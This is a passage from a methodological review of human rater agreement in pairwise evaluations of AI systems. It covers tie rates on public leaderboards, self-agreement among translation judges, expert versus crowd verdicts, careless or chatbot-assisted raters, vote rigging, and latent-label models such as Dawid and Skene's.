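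Even that calculation is optimistic, because the same five people made all the judgments. The researchers also used the same verdicts to identify the best and worst systems and to measure agreement. If the verdicts heavily favored one system over another by chance, the two would be further apart in the ranking and the measured agreement on that pair would be higher.

Average agreement across all six systems is 55.0%, which is hard to reconcile with agreement rising steadily as systems get further apart in the ranking. Most of the 15 pairs are further apart than first and second place, so a steady rise should put the average well above the 55.3% for that pair. If every pair had the same number of comparisons, the 13 pairs other than the two extremes averaged only 53.6%.

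Elicit, a commercial research assistant that came fifth, explains part of this. Agreement rises to 57.0% without it, so the five pairs that include it must have averaged about 51%. The researchers suspect that putting all the reports into one format hurt Elicit's, and experts in a follow-up study often found its claims confusing. But even without Elicit and the two extreme pairs, the remaining eight pairs averaged about 55%, the same as the pair of top two systems. The ranking gives only the order of the systems, so the top two may not have been the closest pair in quality.

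Hwang and colleagues suggest that their raters agreed less than those in similar studies partly because they compared several systems of similar quality. They may be right, but outputs of similar quality do not always produce low agreement. Lv and colleagues kept only the best two candidate reports for each question, and their raters still agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

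The automatic judge gives firmer evidence that distance matters. It matched the experts on 43.4% of comparisons between the best two systems and 83.7% between the best and worst, a difference far too large to be chance. *ReFigBench* reports a similar result with many more verdicts. Its automatic judge matched people's choices 46.7% of the time when it scored two figures less than two points apart, 58.2% when the gap was two to five points, and 72.4% over all gaps. These percentages measure how well a judge predicts people's choices, not how often people agree with one another.

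The experts may have agreed about the systems without agreeing about individual questions. Suppose that on every question, an expert had an 83.7% chance of preferring the best system to the worst, and the automatic judge always preferred the best system. The judge would then match an expert 83.7% of the time, and two experts would match each other 71% to 73% of the time, depending on how many of the experts' other verdicts were ties. Both figures fit the table. The rise in agreement from 55.3% to 73.1% would then come entirely from one system's overall lead, and kappa coded by system would be zero.

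### Expertise and the weight given to each criterion

Hwang and colleagues also asked whether experts judge differently on topics they know well. In one condition, four experts chose questions in or near their field. In the other, all five wrote questions about their own research. The automatic judge matched the experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of comparisons in the first condition and 57.3% in the second. Hwang and colleagues conclude that automatic judges resemble a general researcher more than a specialist.

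The first condition had only 60 comparisons and the second had 75, so a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance. The second condition also added an expert, replaced Elicit with another system, and used the raters' own questions. Only one expert judged each comparison, so the experiment does not show whether experts agree with one another more or less than generalists do.

A follow-up gives better evidence that expertise changes how people see a disagreement. The researchers showed experts 151 passages whose relevance they and the automatic judge had disagreed about, often with the judge's reasons. Experts kept their own answer about 15% to 17% of the time, whether they were working near their field or on their own questions. Otherwise, those working near their field more often switched to the judge's answer, while those working on their own questions more often called the difference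 subjective. The reported p-value of 0.004 assumes that the 151 passages are independent, but they came from only 20 questions.

The researchers also had the experts score each report on relevance, coverage and citations to find out what they valued. One expert's rankings most closely followed their scores for relevance and coverage, while another's followed relevance and whether the citations supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues take such differences as evidence that much of the disagreement comes from personal standards of quality rather than random noise.

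This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Most experts ranked reports on ten questions, which gives 30 pairwise comparisons each, so the correlations are imprecise. Each expert also judged different questions. An expert whose questions produced reports with bad citations would appear to care more about citations. Having all five experts score the same reports would separate differences in their standards from differences in their questions.

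### Arguments with small, medium and large gaps

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) compared human agreement on close and distant pairs of outputs. The outputs were arguments for banning single-use plastics. GPT-5-mini, the automatic judge, had already compared thousands of them, and those comparisons gave each argument a score. To check the judge, the researchers picked 50 pairs with small, medium or large gaps in score and recruited 288 crowd workers in the United States. About 58 of the workers judged each pair, choosing the more persuasive argument.

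| Gap in the judge's scores | Pairs | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17 | 58.4% | 0.164 | 67.2% |
| Medium | 17 | 51.5% | 0.031 | 59.3% |
| Large | 16 | 58.3% | 0.160 | 69.3% |

People agreed no more on the large gaps than on the small ones. With so many raters, the split for each pair of arguments is fairly precise, but each group has few pairs. One pair that splits 90 to 10 instead of evenly adds almost two points to its group's average.

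The main problem is that GPT-5-mini's scores defined the gaps. Its choice matched the human majority's on 12 of 17 small-gap pairs, 12 of 17 medium-gap pairs and 12 of 16 large-gap pairs. If its scores had measured what people find persuasive, its choice should have matched the majority's much more often when the gap was large. An agreement rate of 58.4% corresponds to a typical split of about 70 to 30 among raters, so people clearly favored one argument in many of the pairs that GPT-5-mini scored as nearly equal.

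The same model wrote all the arguments, so the experiment varied the distance between outputs rather than between systems. The results show that an automatic score can be a poor predictor of which items people will disagree on.

### Two sizes of the same image generator

The clearest drop in agreement for close systems comes from a study of image generators that are now out of date. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (Arabzadeh, Diaz and He, 2024) compared system A, system B and a smaller version of B called B′. For each prompt, three raters saw eight images from each of two systems and rated their preference on a five-point scale, with "the same" in the middle. The study used 500 prompts of each of three types: short photo captions, longer descriptions of photos, and prompts that people had typed into a demonstration site.

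The table gives the share of prompts on which all three raters agreed, ignoring whether they called the winner "much" or "somewhat" better.

| Prompts | A and B | A and B′ | B and B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short captions | 64.6% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Long descriptions | 71.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Users' prompts | 51.7% | 51.7% | 33.9% |

Agreement was lowest for B and B′ on every type of prompt. With 500 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the evidence for this difference is weak on the captions and descriptions but very strong on the users' prompts. B and B′ were almost indistinguishable on the users' prompts. Raters called them the same on more than 36% of those prompts, and the shares preferring each system differed by less than four percentage points.

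The drop depends on the scale. When raters also had to match on "much" or "somewhat", all three agreed on 27.5% of users' prompts for A and B, 28.3% for A and B′, and 29.7% for B and B′. Raters have more chances to disagree about the size of a difference when the two systems are far apart.

Ties between A and B became rarer as the prompts became harder, falling from 26% on short captions to 17% on long descriptions and 12% on users' prompts. Arabzadeh and colleagues suggest that both systems do well on simple prompts, but that one of them is more likely to fail on a hard prompt. This explanation fits the long descriptions better than the users' prompts, because the researchers kept a user's prompt only if both A and B had received positive feedback on it.

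The users' prompts had the fewest ties between A and B but also the least agreement. Many of these prompts specified a style or mood, such as "A cozy reading nook in a library". Raters may have had clear but differing preferences about such images.

*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of language models, also found more ties between different sizes of one model than between models from different families. But it counted an item as a tie when the panel's averaged votes were close enough, with a threshold of 0.2 within a family and 0.1 across families. The wider threshold would itself produce more ties within families.

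Their result on individual prompts is more useful. For pairs of models from the same family, they ranked prompts by how differently the two models behaved, using the probabilities the models gave to their own words. In the top fifth of prompts, ties were 55% rarer than in a random selection for one family and 22% rarer for another. The measure worked less well for models from different families, and in one comparison ties became slightly more common.

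### Draws on public comparison sites

On a site such as Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models, and pick the better one or declare a draw. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three collections of these "battles": 106,000 between text models, 24,000 between models that search the web, and 30,000 between models that interpret images. They found that 30% to 40% of the battles were draws, and argue that a draw is mostly a sign of an easy question and does not mean the models are equally good.

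In the text battles, draws were about equally common at almost every difference between the two models' ratings. The risk ratio compares the frequency of draws at one rating difference with the frequency elsewhere, so 1 means no difference, and it was close to 1 in nearly every case. Draws were rarer only among the 10% of battles with the largest rating differences, where the ratios were between 0.89 and 0.96.

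The prompt had a larger effect on how often battles ended in draws. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were more common on prompts rated 0 for difficulty (risk ratio 1.37) or 0 for subjectivity (1.35). If 35% of other battles are draws, these ratios imply a draw rate of about 48% on such prompts. The most subjective prompts were more likely to produce a winner. The two effects probably overlap, because a simple factual question would be rated low on both.

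### Ratings that ignore draws

Tang and colleagues also tested how rating systems should treat draws. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a model with rating $R$ has an expected score against an opponent with rating $R'$ of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R' - R)/400}}$$

After each battle, a model's rating changes by $K(y - E)$, where $y$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the model's expected score, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. If a model rated 1100 is compared with one rated 1000 and $K$ is 10, the stronger model's expected score is 0.64, so a win raises its rating by 3.6 points. A draw lowers its rating by 1.4 points and raises the weaker model's by the same amount, so draws always bring unequal ratings closer together.

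The researchers went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They predicted a draw when the two expected scores were within a set margin. Then they repeated the process but left the ratings unchanged after every draw, while still including draws when they scored the predictions. If a draw meant that the models were equal, skipping these updates should have made the predictions worse.

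With Elo ratings, accuracy on the search battles rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Averaged over the three collections, the relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and between 0.5% and 1.1% for three other rating systems. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so having fewer updates does not explain the gain.

Ignoring draws also spreads the ratings out, which changes how often the method predicts a draw. The researchers therefore tried a range of margins, and ignoring draws remained better. Ignoring draws also improved accuracy in most cases when they predicted only which model would win. This second check is more convincing because those predictions depend only on which rating is higher.

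The experiment tests the usual rule, which counts a draw as half a win and half a loss. It shows that this rule gives draws too much influence on the ratings. It does not show that draws are equally common however far apart the systems are.

In fact, the number of draws should barely change over most of the distances in these data, even if closeness does matter. In a standard model of ties that Roger Davidson published in 1970, two systems with strengths $a$ and $b$ tie with probability

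$$\frac{\nu\sqrt{ab}}{a + b + \nu\sqrt{ab}}$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. If equal systems tie 35% of the time, the rate is still 34% when the favourite wins 61% of decided battles. It falls to 30% when the favourite wins 80%, and to 24% when it wins 90%. In the text battles, the higher-rated model won only about 61% of the decided ones, so most of the gaps were modest. The nearly flat risk ratios are about what this model predicts.

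Tang and colleagues are therefore right that a single draw is weak evidence that two models are equal. But their data do not rule out the usual view that draws become rarer when one system is much better.

*Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) found that the chance of a draw in chess depends on the players' average rating, even when the difference between their ratings is the same. Raters may likewise declare more ties between two strong models answering an easy question than between two weak models with the same difference in strength.

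### Why draws and disagreement can differ

Only one rater judges each battle on a public site, so a battle cannot show whether raters disagree. A tie may also depend on that rater's habits, since *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* found that some raters call ties far more readily than others.

Ties can be more common on items where raters agree more. Suppose that on an easy factual question, 80% of raters would call a tie and the rest would split evenly between the two outputs. Two raters would then agree 66% of the time. If nobody called a tie on a request for a poem and half preferred each version, two raters would agree 50% of the time. This fits both the frequent ties on objective prompts and the low agreement on the users' image prompts, which had few ties between A and B.

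*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) explains that when raters must choose one of two outputs, their chance of disagreeing on an item depends on the average vote for that item. The two models' ratings are not enough to determine that average. Two models with equal ratings can each win half the items by a wide margin, in which case raters would rarely disagree.

A comparison by Itzhak and colleagues suggests that two systems with an even win rate can still produce items with a clear winner. Automatic judges choosing for a beginner preferred Gemini 3 Pro to Gemma 3 4B, a far smaller model, on only 48% of the original programming problems. Yet when six graduate students compared answers from this pair of models and one other pair, they agreed 94% of the time. The researchers had selected comparisons on which at least two automatic judges agreed, so the 94% figure is little guide to agreement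 on typical items.

Ties may also have been so common between B and B′ because these were two sizes of the same system and probably made similar images. On a public site, two models with the same rating may come from different companies and answer quite differently, so a user can have a strong preference even though the models win equally often overall.

### Results that still conflict

Differences in strength alone are unlikely to explain why tie rates varied so much more on the users' image prompts than on the public sites. On the image prompts, raters judged the outputs to be the same three times as often when comparing B with B′ as when comparing A with B. In Davidson's model, a change that large would require one of A and B to win about 98% of the comparisons that weren't ties. On the public sites, draws were at most 11% rarer at the widest gaps in strength. Similarity between the outputs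 could account for the difference, but neither study measured it separately from quality.

The evidence on agreement is also mixed. Agreement fell sharply for the two similar image generators on users' prompts, and may have risen for the best and worst research systems. In *Whose Gold?*, the gap between two models made almost no difference to how often experts and crowd workers disagreed. In the argument study, agreement did not rise with the gap between arguments. That gap was an automatic judge's estimate, which may be why it did not predict agreement, but this would not explain why agreement was much lower in the middle group.

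None of these comparisons of close and distant systems reports how often a rater gave the same verdict when judging the same item again. If agreement does fall when two systems are close, raters might be choosing almost at random, or they might be relying on personal taste because the differences in quality are small.

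## Comparing raters: carelessness, expertise and taste

Although self-agreement is easy to measure, researchers rarely report it. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the Association for Computational Linguistics' archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported it. More than half of those were about machine translation.

### Judges of machine translation

The longest record of rater agreement comes from WMT, a yearly competition in which judges ranked up to five translations of a sentence, with ties allowed. The organizers turned each ranking into pairwise verdicts. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) lists the average kappas for five years.

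| Year | Between judges | Same judge twice |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.330 | 0.407 |
| 2013 | 0.260 | 0.479 |
| 2014 | 0.367 | 0.522 |
| 2015 | 0.405 | 0.595 |
| 2016 | 0.357 | 0.529 |

Every year, judges agreed with themselves more than with one another, but neither kind of agreement was very high. The judges included crowd workers until 2013 and were all researchers from 2014. The translation systems they compared are long out of date.

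The data release for WMT16 also gives raw agreement for 12 translation directions. On average, two judges agreed on 58.9% of comparisons, and one judge repeated a verdict on 70.0%. If $S$ is self-agreement, the share of disagreement that comes from lasting differences between raters is

$$\frac{S - P_o}{1 - P_o}$$

which here is 11.1/41.1, or 27%. The other 73% comes from verdicts that the same judge would not reliably repeat, because the translations were close or the judge's attention slipped.

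### Repeated verdicts since 2025

Studies of current systems have found both much higher and slightly lower self-agreement among raters. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and compare two models' answers. To check 400 of the votes, the same researcher voted again after at least two weeks, and a second expert from a closely related field voted independently. The researchers repeated 94% of their votes, and the second experts agreed with 82%.

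In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, self-agreement was only 68% over 75 comparisons (95% interval about 57% to 79%), far below the figure for the scientists. It was 74% when the first verdict was "much better" and 59% when it was "slightly better". The raters were judging replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they knew who was asking and why, and missing context can't explain their changes of mind. One likely reason for the lower figure is that the same model wrote both replies in each pair, one with access to facts about the user and one without, whereas the scientists compared different models.

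Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowd workers label 200 short texts for offensiveness, sentiment and two linguistic properties, then label them again two weeks later. The researchers chose texts on which earlier raters had disagreed.

| Study | Two raters agree | One rater repeats a verdict | Disagreement due to lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT16 | 58.9% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |
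| *SciArena* | 82% | 94% | 67% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | not measured | 68.0% | unknown |

The 67% for *SciArena* is probably too high as an estimate of taste. People on the site vote on questions they asked themselves, so the original voter knew what the answer was for, while the second expert had to guess. Voters may also have remembered their questions when they judged the answers again two weeks later. The gap between experts' agreement with each other and with themselves was widest in the humanities and social sciences (78% and 96%) and narrowest in healthcare (87% and 91%). Taste would produce that pattern, but so would vaguer questions in the humanities. With only 100 questions per field, the contrast between fields is also rather uncertain.

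A gap can also appear because some raters guess and others don't, but this is unlikely to explain the crowd workers' gap. Their self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, while someone guessing throughout would have scored 50% or less. The standard deviation was 4.3 points, and chance alone would produce about 3 points with 200 texts each, so inconsistency was spread fairly evenly over the group. However, everyone had a perfect approval record on the recruitment site, and 14 of the 30 people who started never finished, so the least careful raters may be missing from these scores.

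### Strict and lenient raters

Some lasting differences between raters are only in how they use the scale. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. At least four of them scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on 18 qualities, such as accuracy and rapport.

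Müller and colleagues first used a model that requires raters to give the same absolute score. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations, was 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities. A second model, with a separate term for each rater's strictness, gave reliabilities of 0.12 to 0.30 for a single rater and 0.41 to 0.69 for the average of about five. They conclude that differences in strictness eliminated absolute agreement, but that raters still put the conversations in much the same order.

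The conclusion is plausible, but the zeros look like a fitting error. The first model counts differences in raters' strictness as leftover variation, and the second model's single-rater figure also includes them in the denominator. Both formulas therefore divide the variation between conversations by the total variation, so they should give about the same answer. They do for the one remaining quality, transparency, where both give 0.22. Krippendorff's alpha, which also falls when raters differ in strictness, was between 0.14 and 0.28, close to the second model's figures and well above zero.

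A single reader's score is a poor guide to a conversation, but averaging five readers' scores gives a usable rating, at least for accuracy and satisfaction. Even five readers were not enough for rapport and humanness, which the person in the conversation would have felt but an outside reader has to infer.

### Experts against crowd workers

Experts might disagree with crowd workers because they catch errors that others miss, or because they want something different from an answer. In *Whose Gold?*, Anik Jha compared the verdicts of the two experts who rated each MultiPref item with those of the two crowd workers who rated it. The outputs came from six models.

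The two experts disagreed on half the items, so the "expert verdict" often depends on a rule for breaking ties between them. Depending on the rule, the expert and crowd pools chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items. To avoid choosing a rule, Jha relies on the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, another collection, the benchmark's own authors and recruited experts gave different verdicts on 30.5% of 246 such items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

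These percentages don't prove that the pools differ, because two pairs of raters from a single pool would also disagree. If 65% of all raters, expert or not, prefer one output on every item, 15% prefer the other and 20% call a tie, two raters will agree 48.5% of the time. If we then pick two pairs of raters at random and keep only the items on which the raters within each pair agree with each other, the pairs will give different verdicts on 23.2% of those items and name opposite winners on 8.1%. These figures are very close to Jha's, even though they assume no difference between experts and crowd workers. A better test would check whether an expert and a crowd worker agree less often than two experts or two crowd workers do.

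Jha's results for automatic judges are stronger evidence of a real difference between the crowd and the experts. Three language models each matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, and none of the 95% intervals includes zero. If the two pools were interchangeable, the judges would have matched them equally. Jha first suspected that the experts' labels were noisier, but withdrew the idea because the judges with the least position bias favored the crowd least. Noisier expert labels would have produced the opposite pattern.

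The pools disagreed on 48.1% of items in the third with the closest models, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% in the third with the most widely separated models. These figures average about 50%, twice the rate on unanimous items, so they presumably cover all the items, including those that a tie-breaking rule decided. They therefore partly reflect disagreement among the experts.

### Would another pool change the ranking?

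Both pools put the six models in the same order, which Jha argues was partly luck. When the pool changed, the shifts in the models' win rates had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the shifts in the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. From top to bottom, the gaps between neighbors in the ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The pair separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping places.

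To estimate the effect of more models, Jha spreads ten evenly over the same range, which puts neighbors 2.2 points apart. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, each neighboring pair keeps its order with probability 0.80. If the nine pairs are also independent, all nine keep their order with probability 0.80⁹, or about 0.14, so the chance of at least one swap is 0.86. With 20 models, that chance is 0.9997.

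As a check, Jha resampled the items and found that the two pools ranked the six real models differently in 28% of resamples. This result does not support the extrapolation, because the formula gives about 61% when it uses the real gaps between the models. The formula also gives 28% for six evenly spaced models, but the real models are not evenly spaced, so the match is a coincidence.

The 1.9 points also include chance variation. The published disagreement rates imply that sampling alone would produce shifts of about one point even if the pools had identical preferences. So the pools probably do differ slightly in which models they favor, and a larger study would have fewer swaps than the formula predicts. The general warning still seems right, since many of the dozens of models in public rankings are less than 2.2 points apart, although swapping two models that close is a small error.

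### Does expertise reduce noise or change taste?

Expertise seems to make raters more consistent without making their standards more alike. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence in text before and after a long period of practice. Agreement between experts (alpha) was 0.383 before and 0.405 after, while agreement between non-experts was 0.290 and 0.286. Experts also agreed more with their own earlier labels (0.514, against 0.394 for non-experts). Self-agreement therefore exceeded agreement with others by about 0.12 for experts and 0.11 for non-experts. However, the task was not a comparison of outputs, and self-agreement was lower partly because some people changed their labels after learning something.

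*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) compared how chatbot developers, crowd workers and students rated conversations with four chatbots, all now obsolete. When choosing which of two conversations was better overall, developers agreed with each other perfectly (an alpha of 1.00), and crowd workers agreed with each other less (0.47). Agreement between developers and crowd workers was only 0.22. The study had only three developers, and only 11 pairs of conversations had verdicts from two of them, so these results are weak evidence that developers share a professional standard that outsiders don't.

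Finch and colleagues recommend scoring conversations one at a time rather than choosing between pairs, because the size of the differences between chatbots then depended less on which group of raters judged them. Sample size may explain part of this, since the developers scored 177 conversations but compared only 72 pairs, and smaller samples make two groups of raters look further apart by chance.

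Raters can fall into groups even when they can all see the right answer. In *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction* (2025), people saw two computer-generated wireframes and chose the one that better matched a correct model. Agreement averaged about 80% overall and 85% within clusters of similar raters, counting half when only one rater called a tie. Most people judged around 3,500 pairs, so these clusters are unlikely to be due to chance. The raters apparently disagreed about which errors mattered more, much as the experts who ranked research reports seemed to weigh relevance and citations differently.

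### Catching careless raters

Researchers usually look for carelessness with attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, used batches of 30 posts, three of which told raters which label to pick. It excluded anyone who missed at least two of the three. This rule would be weak in pairwise comparison, because a rater who picks A or B at random would fail it only half the time.

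Passing a check also shows very little about how well someone makes harder judgments. The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two responses were, and gave identical responses the top score 46 times out of 48. But when two raters scored the same ordinary pairs for similarity of meaning, their scores correlated at only 0.445. Müller and colleagues used two attention checks, a deliberately incoherent conversation and a time limit to remove seven of 124 people, and the remaining raters still gave the low reliabilities above.

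A check that resembles the real task is much harder to pass. In a trial alongside the 2016 translation competition, crowd workers scored single translations, and the organizers added copies in which a random phrase replaced some of the words. Bojar and colleagues kept only workers who scored the damaged copies significantly lower than the originals. Of the 1,307 workers who rated meaning, 735 (56%) passed, as did 380 (44%) of the 864 who rated fluency. Some of the others may have rated too few damaged copies to reach significance, but probably not all of them were reading carefully. A pairwise study could run a similar check by damaging one output and seeing whether raters prefer the other.

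Removing raters who disagree with everyone else is riskier. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* left out a sixth rater, whose agreement with the other five was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among those five. A difference that small could easily reflect a minority taste. Asking the sixth rater to judge some pairs again would have helped show whether it did, but nobody asked. Nobody asked the seven suspected guessers in the 2020 chatbot study to repeat any judgments either.

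Filtering raters by agreement works especially poorly on open-ended questions. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) recruited four computer science students who cared about the task, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. Their kappas on five aspects of quality ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27, so such a filter would have excluded conscientious people. Zhao, Rush and Goyal suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the systems instead, because people who disagree about single answers often agree about which systems are better.

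### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who copies a chatbot's verdict can pass all of these tests. Two raters who consult the same chatbot also tend to agree with each other, so copying, unlike guessing, raises measured agreement.

AI-assisted submissions seem to be rare in online studies. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, with their 712,930 submissions. All of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. About 68% had used it on a study, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of those AI-assisted submissions.

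The average understates some of the risk for preference studies. More than half of the assisted submissions included help with a subjective answer, such as an opinion or evaluation, and about half involved a choice, a rating or another short fixed answer. Assistance was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and comparing two long reports is such a task. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted work, so requiring a good approval record does not exclude these workers. Sehgal and colleagues could not see the workers' use of other chatbots, which most of them also used.

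Software that detects machine-written prose can't tell whether a rater copied an answer from a language model when the answer is a single choice. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes scoring workers on the information their answers contain beyond what a language model would supply. This removes the reward for copying, but an honest rater whose choices happen to match the model's would also score badly.

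### What bad votes do to a ranking

Hostile raters can create a lead where none exists, while raters who vote at random only shrink an existing one. If 10% of votes always go to one system and the rest split evenly, that system wins 55% of the votes.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal altered some of 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, making them either random or favorable to a chosen model. When 10% of the votes were random, one of the three models they followed fell from 36th to 41st, another rose from 39th to 34th, and the third stayed 21st. This looks like closely matched models changing places by chance, because random votes favor no model, and the one that rose five places fell two when only 5% of the votes were random. Zhao, Rush and Goyal instead take the changes as a sign that indifferent voters can corrupt a ranking. Votes for a chosen model had a more consistent effect, and each of the three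 rose at least four places when it received 10% of the votes this way.

An attacker may need far fewer votes than that. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated attacks on about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new ones could raise a model's rank. Any given model appears in only about 1% of battles, so waiting for it is slow. But every vote also affects rivals' ratings, so the attacker can use the other 99% of battles to lower them.

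*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of votes can change the top of a ranking. Those votes are chosen because they affect the ranking most, and removing the same number at random would almost never have this effect. The result mainly shows that the leading models are close.

In a study with recruited raters, one person's verdicts could also decide the result. An easy way to check is to recompute the result without each rater in turn. In *JudgmentBench*, the better outputs' win rate was 66.9%, and it stayed between 66.1% and 67.5% whichever rater was removed.

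## Separating the causes within one study

If a study records who gave each verdict, researchers can use statistical models to estimate how much disagreement comes from the items and how much from the raters. But the estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and researchers can't separate some causes unless the study collected the right verdicts.

### One right answer and fallible raters

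The oldest of these models comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often doctors make errors in a patient's record when nobody knows the true answers. The model assumes that each item has one hidden true label and that each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the rater is to give each verdict for each true label.

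If the matrices are known, Bayes's rule gives the probability of each label. We can restate a three-rater example from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) as a comparison in which system A's output is better on 20% of items and system B's is better on the rest.

| Rater | Chooses A when A is better | Chooses A when B is better | Verdict on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
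| 1 | 75% | 40% | A |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | A |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | B |

The probability that A is better and the raters give these verdicts is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The corresponding probability for B is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Given these verdicts, the probability that A is better is therefore 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three raters chose A. A rater who guesses would not change this result, because they choose A equally often whichever output is better, so their vote multiplies both numbers by the same amount.

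In practice the matrices are unknown too, so Dawid and Skene estimate them together with the labels by alternating between two steps. Suppose three raters compare 200 pairs of outputs. They all agree on 98 pairs, rater 3 disagrees with the other two on 66, and raters 1 and 2 each do so on 18. In each group, the majority chose A for half the pairs.

The calculation starts by treating the majority verdict as the truth, which makes raters 1 and 2 each 91% accurate and rater 3 67% accurate. With those accuracies, the majority is right with probability 98% when rater 3 is the only dissenter, but only 67% when rater 1 or 2 is. Recalculating each rater's accuracy with these probabilities in place of the majority verdicts gives 90.1% for raters 1 and 2 and 61.5% for rater 3. Repeating this step brings the estimates to 90% and 60%. Rater 3's first estimate was too high because that rater's own votes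 helped decide the majority.

### Taste counted as error

Three careful raters with stable preferences could have cast the same votes. Rater 3 might like short answers more than the others do and repeat every verdict a month later. The model would still estimate rater 3's accuracy at 60%, because it allows only one right answer per item. Xu and Jurgens note that all models in this family treat disagreement as noise around a hidden label.

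In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, split 80/20 into two groups. Each of 500 items got five verdicts, and on some items the groups held opposite views. Dawid and Skene's model gives each item one label, so it can't match both groups on those items. As such items became more common, the model still recovered the majority's view but increasingly missed the minority's.

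Assuming one true label has a more worrying effect on the estimates of raters' reliability. In Ivey and colleagues' simulation, the correlation between raters' estimated and true reliability was 0.58 for MACE, a later model that also assumes one true label, and 0.81 for their own model, which allows one true label per group. A researcher using a model like MACE could therefore mistake reliable raters for unreliable ones.

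The group model requires each rater's group as an input and assumes that everyone in a group shares the same view. The simulated data fit both requirements perfectly. In a comparison of chatbots, nobody knows in advance which raters like short answers, and age or gender may not predict it well.

Real safety ratings show the same problem. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's model to 350 chatbot conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by more than 100 people. The model assigned a probability above 99% to one label for 98% of the conversations. It also estimated that raters recognized a safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time. The paper interprets these low rates as legitimate disagreement that the model counted as incompetence.

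Such certainty is easy to reach with a large panel. If raters correctly label 80% of unsafe conversations and 55% of safe ones, and 70% of a panel of 110 say "unsafe", the odds that the conversation is unsafe are about 55,000 to one, before allowing for how common unsafe conversations are. The calculation is correct if each conversation really is either safe or unsafe, but it would badly misrepresent what people think, because three in ten of them disagree.

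### Easy and hard items

Dawid and Skene's model gives a rater the same error rates on every item. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added item difficulty. In their model, called GLAD, a rater with skill $\alpha$ labels an item with ease $\beta$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

A rater with a skill of 2 is right 98% of the time when ease is 2, but only 62% of the time when ease is 0.25. For a rater with a skill of 0.5, the figures are 73% and 53%.

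Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters labeling 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for a majority vote. Everyone was right on the easy images, which made the weak raters look better than they were on the hard ones. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but a majority vote would then almost never be wrong. The reverse ratio would produce an error rate of about 10%.)

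GLAD also did better than majority vote at telling genuine smiles from social ones in photographs. Its labels matched those of certified experts on 78% of 160 images, compared with 72% for majority vote. This is a fair test because a genuine smile uses a particular muscle around the eyes, so there is a right answer.

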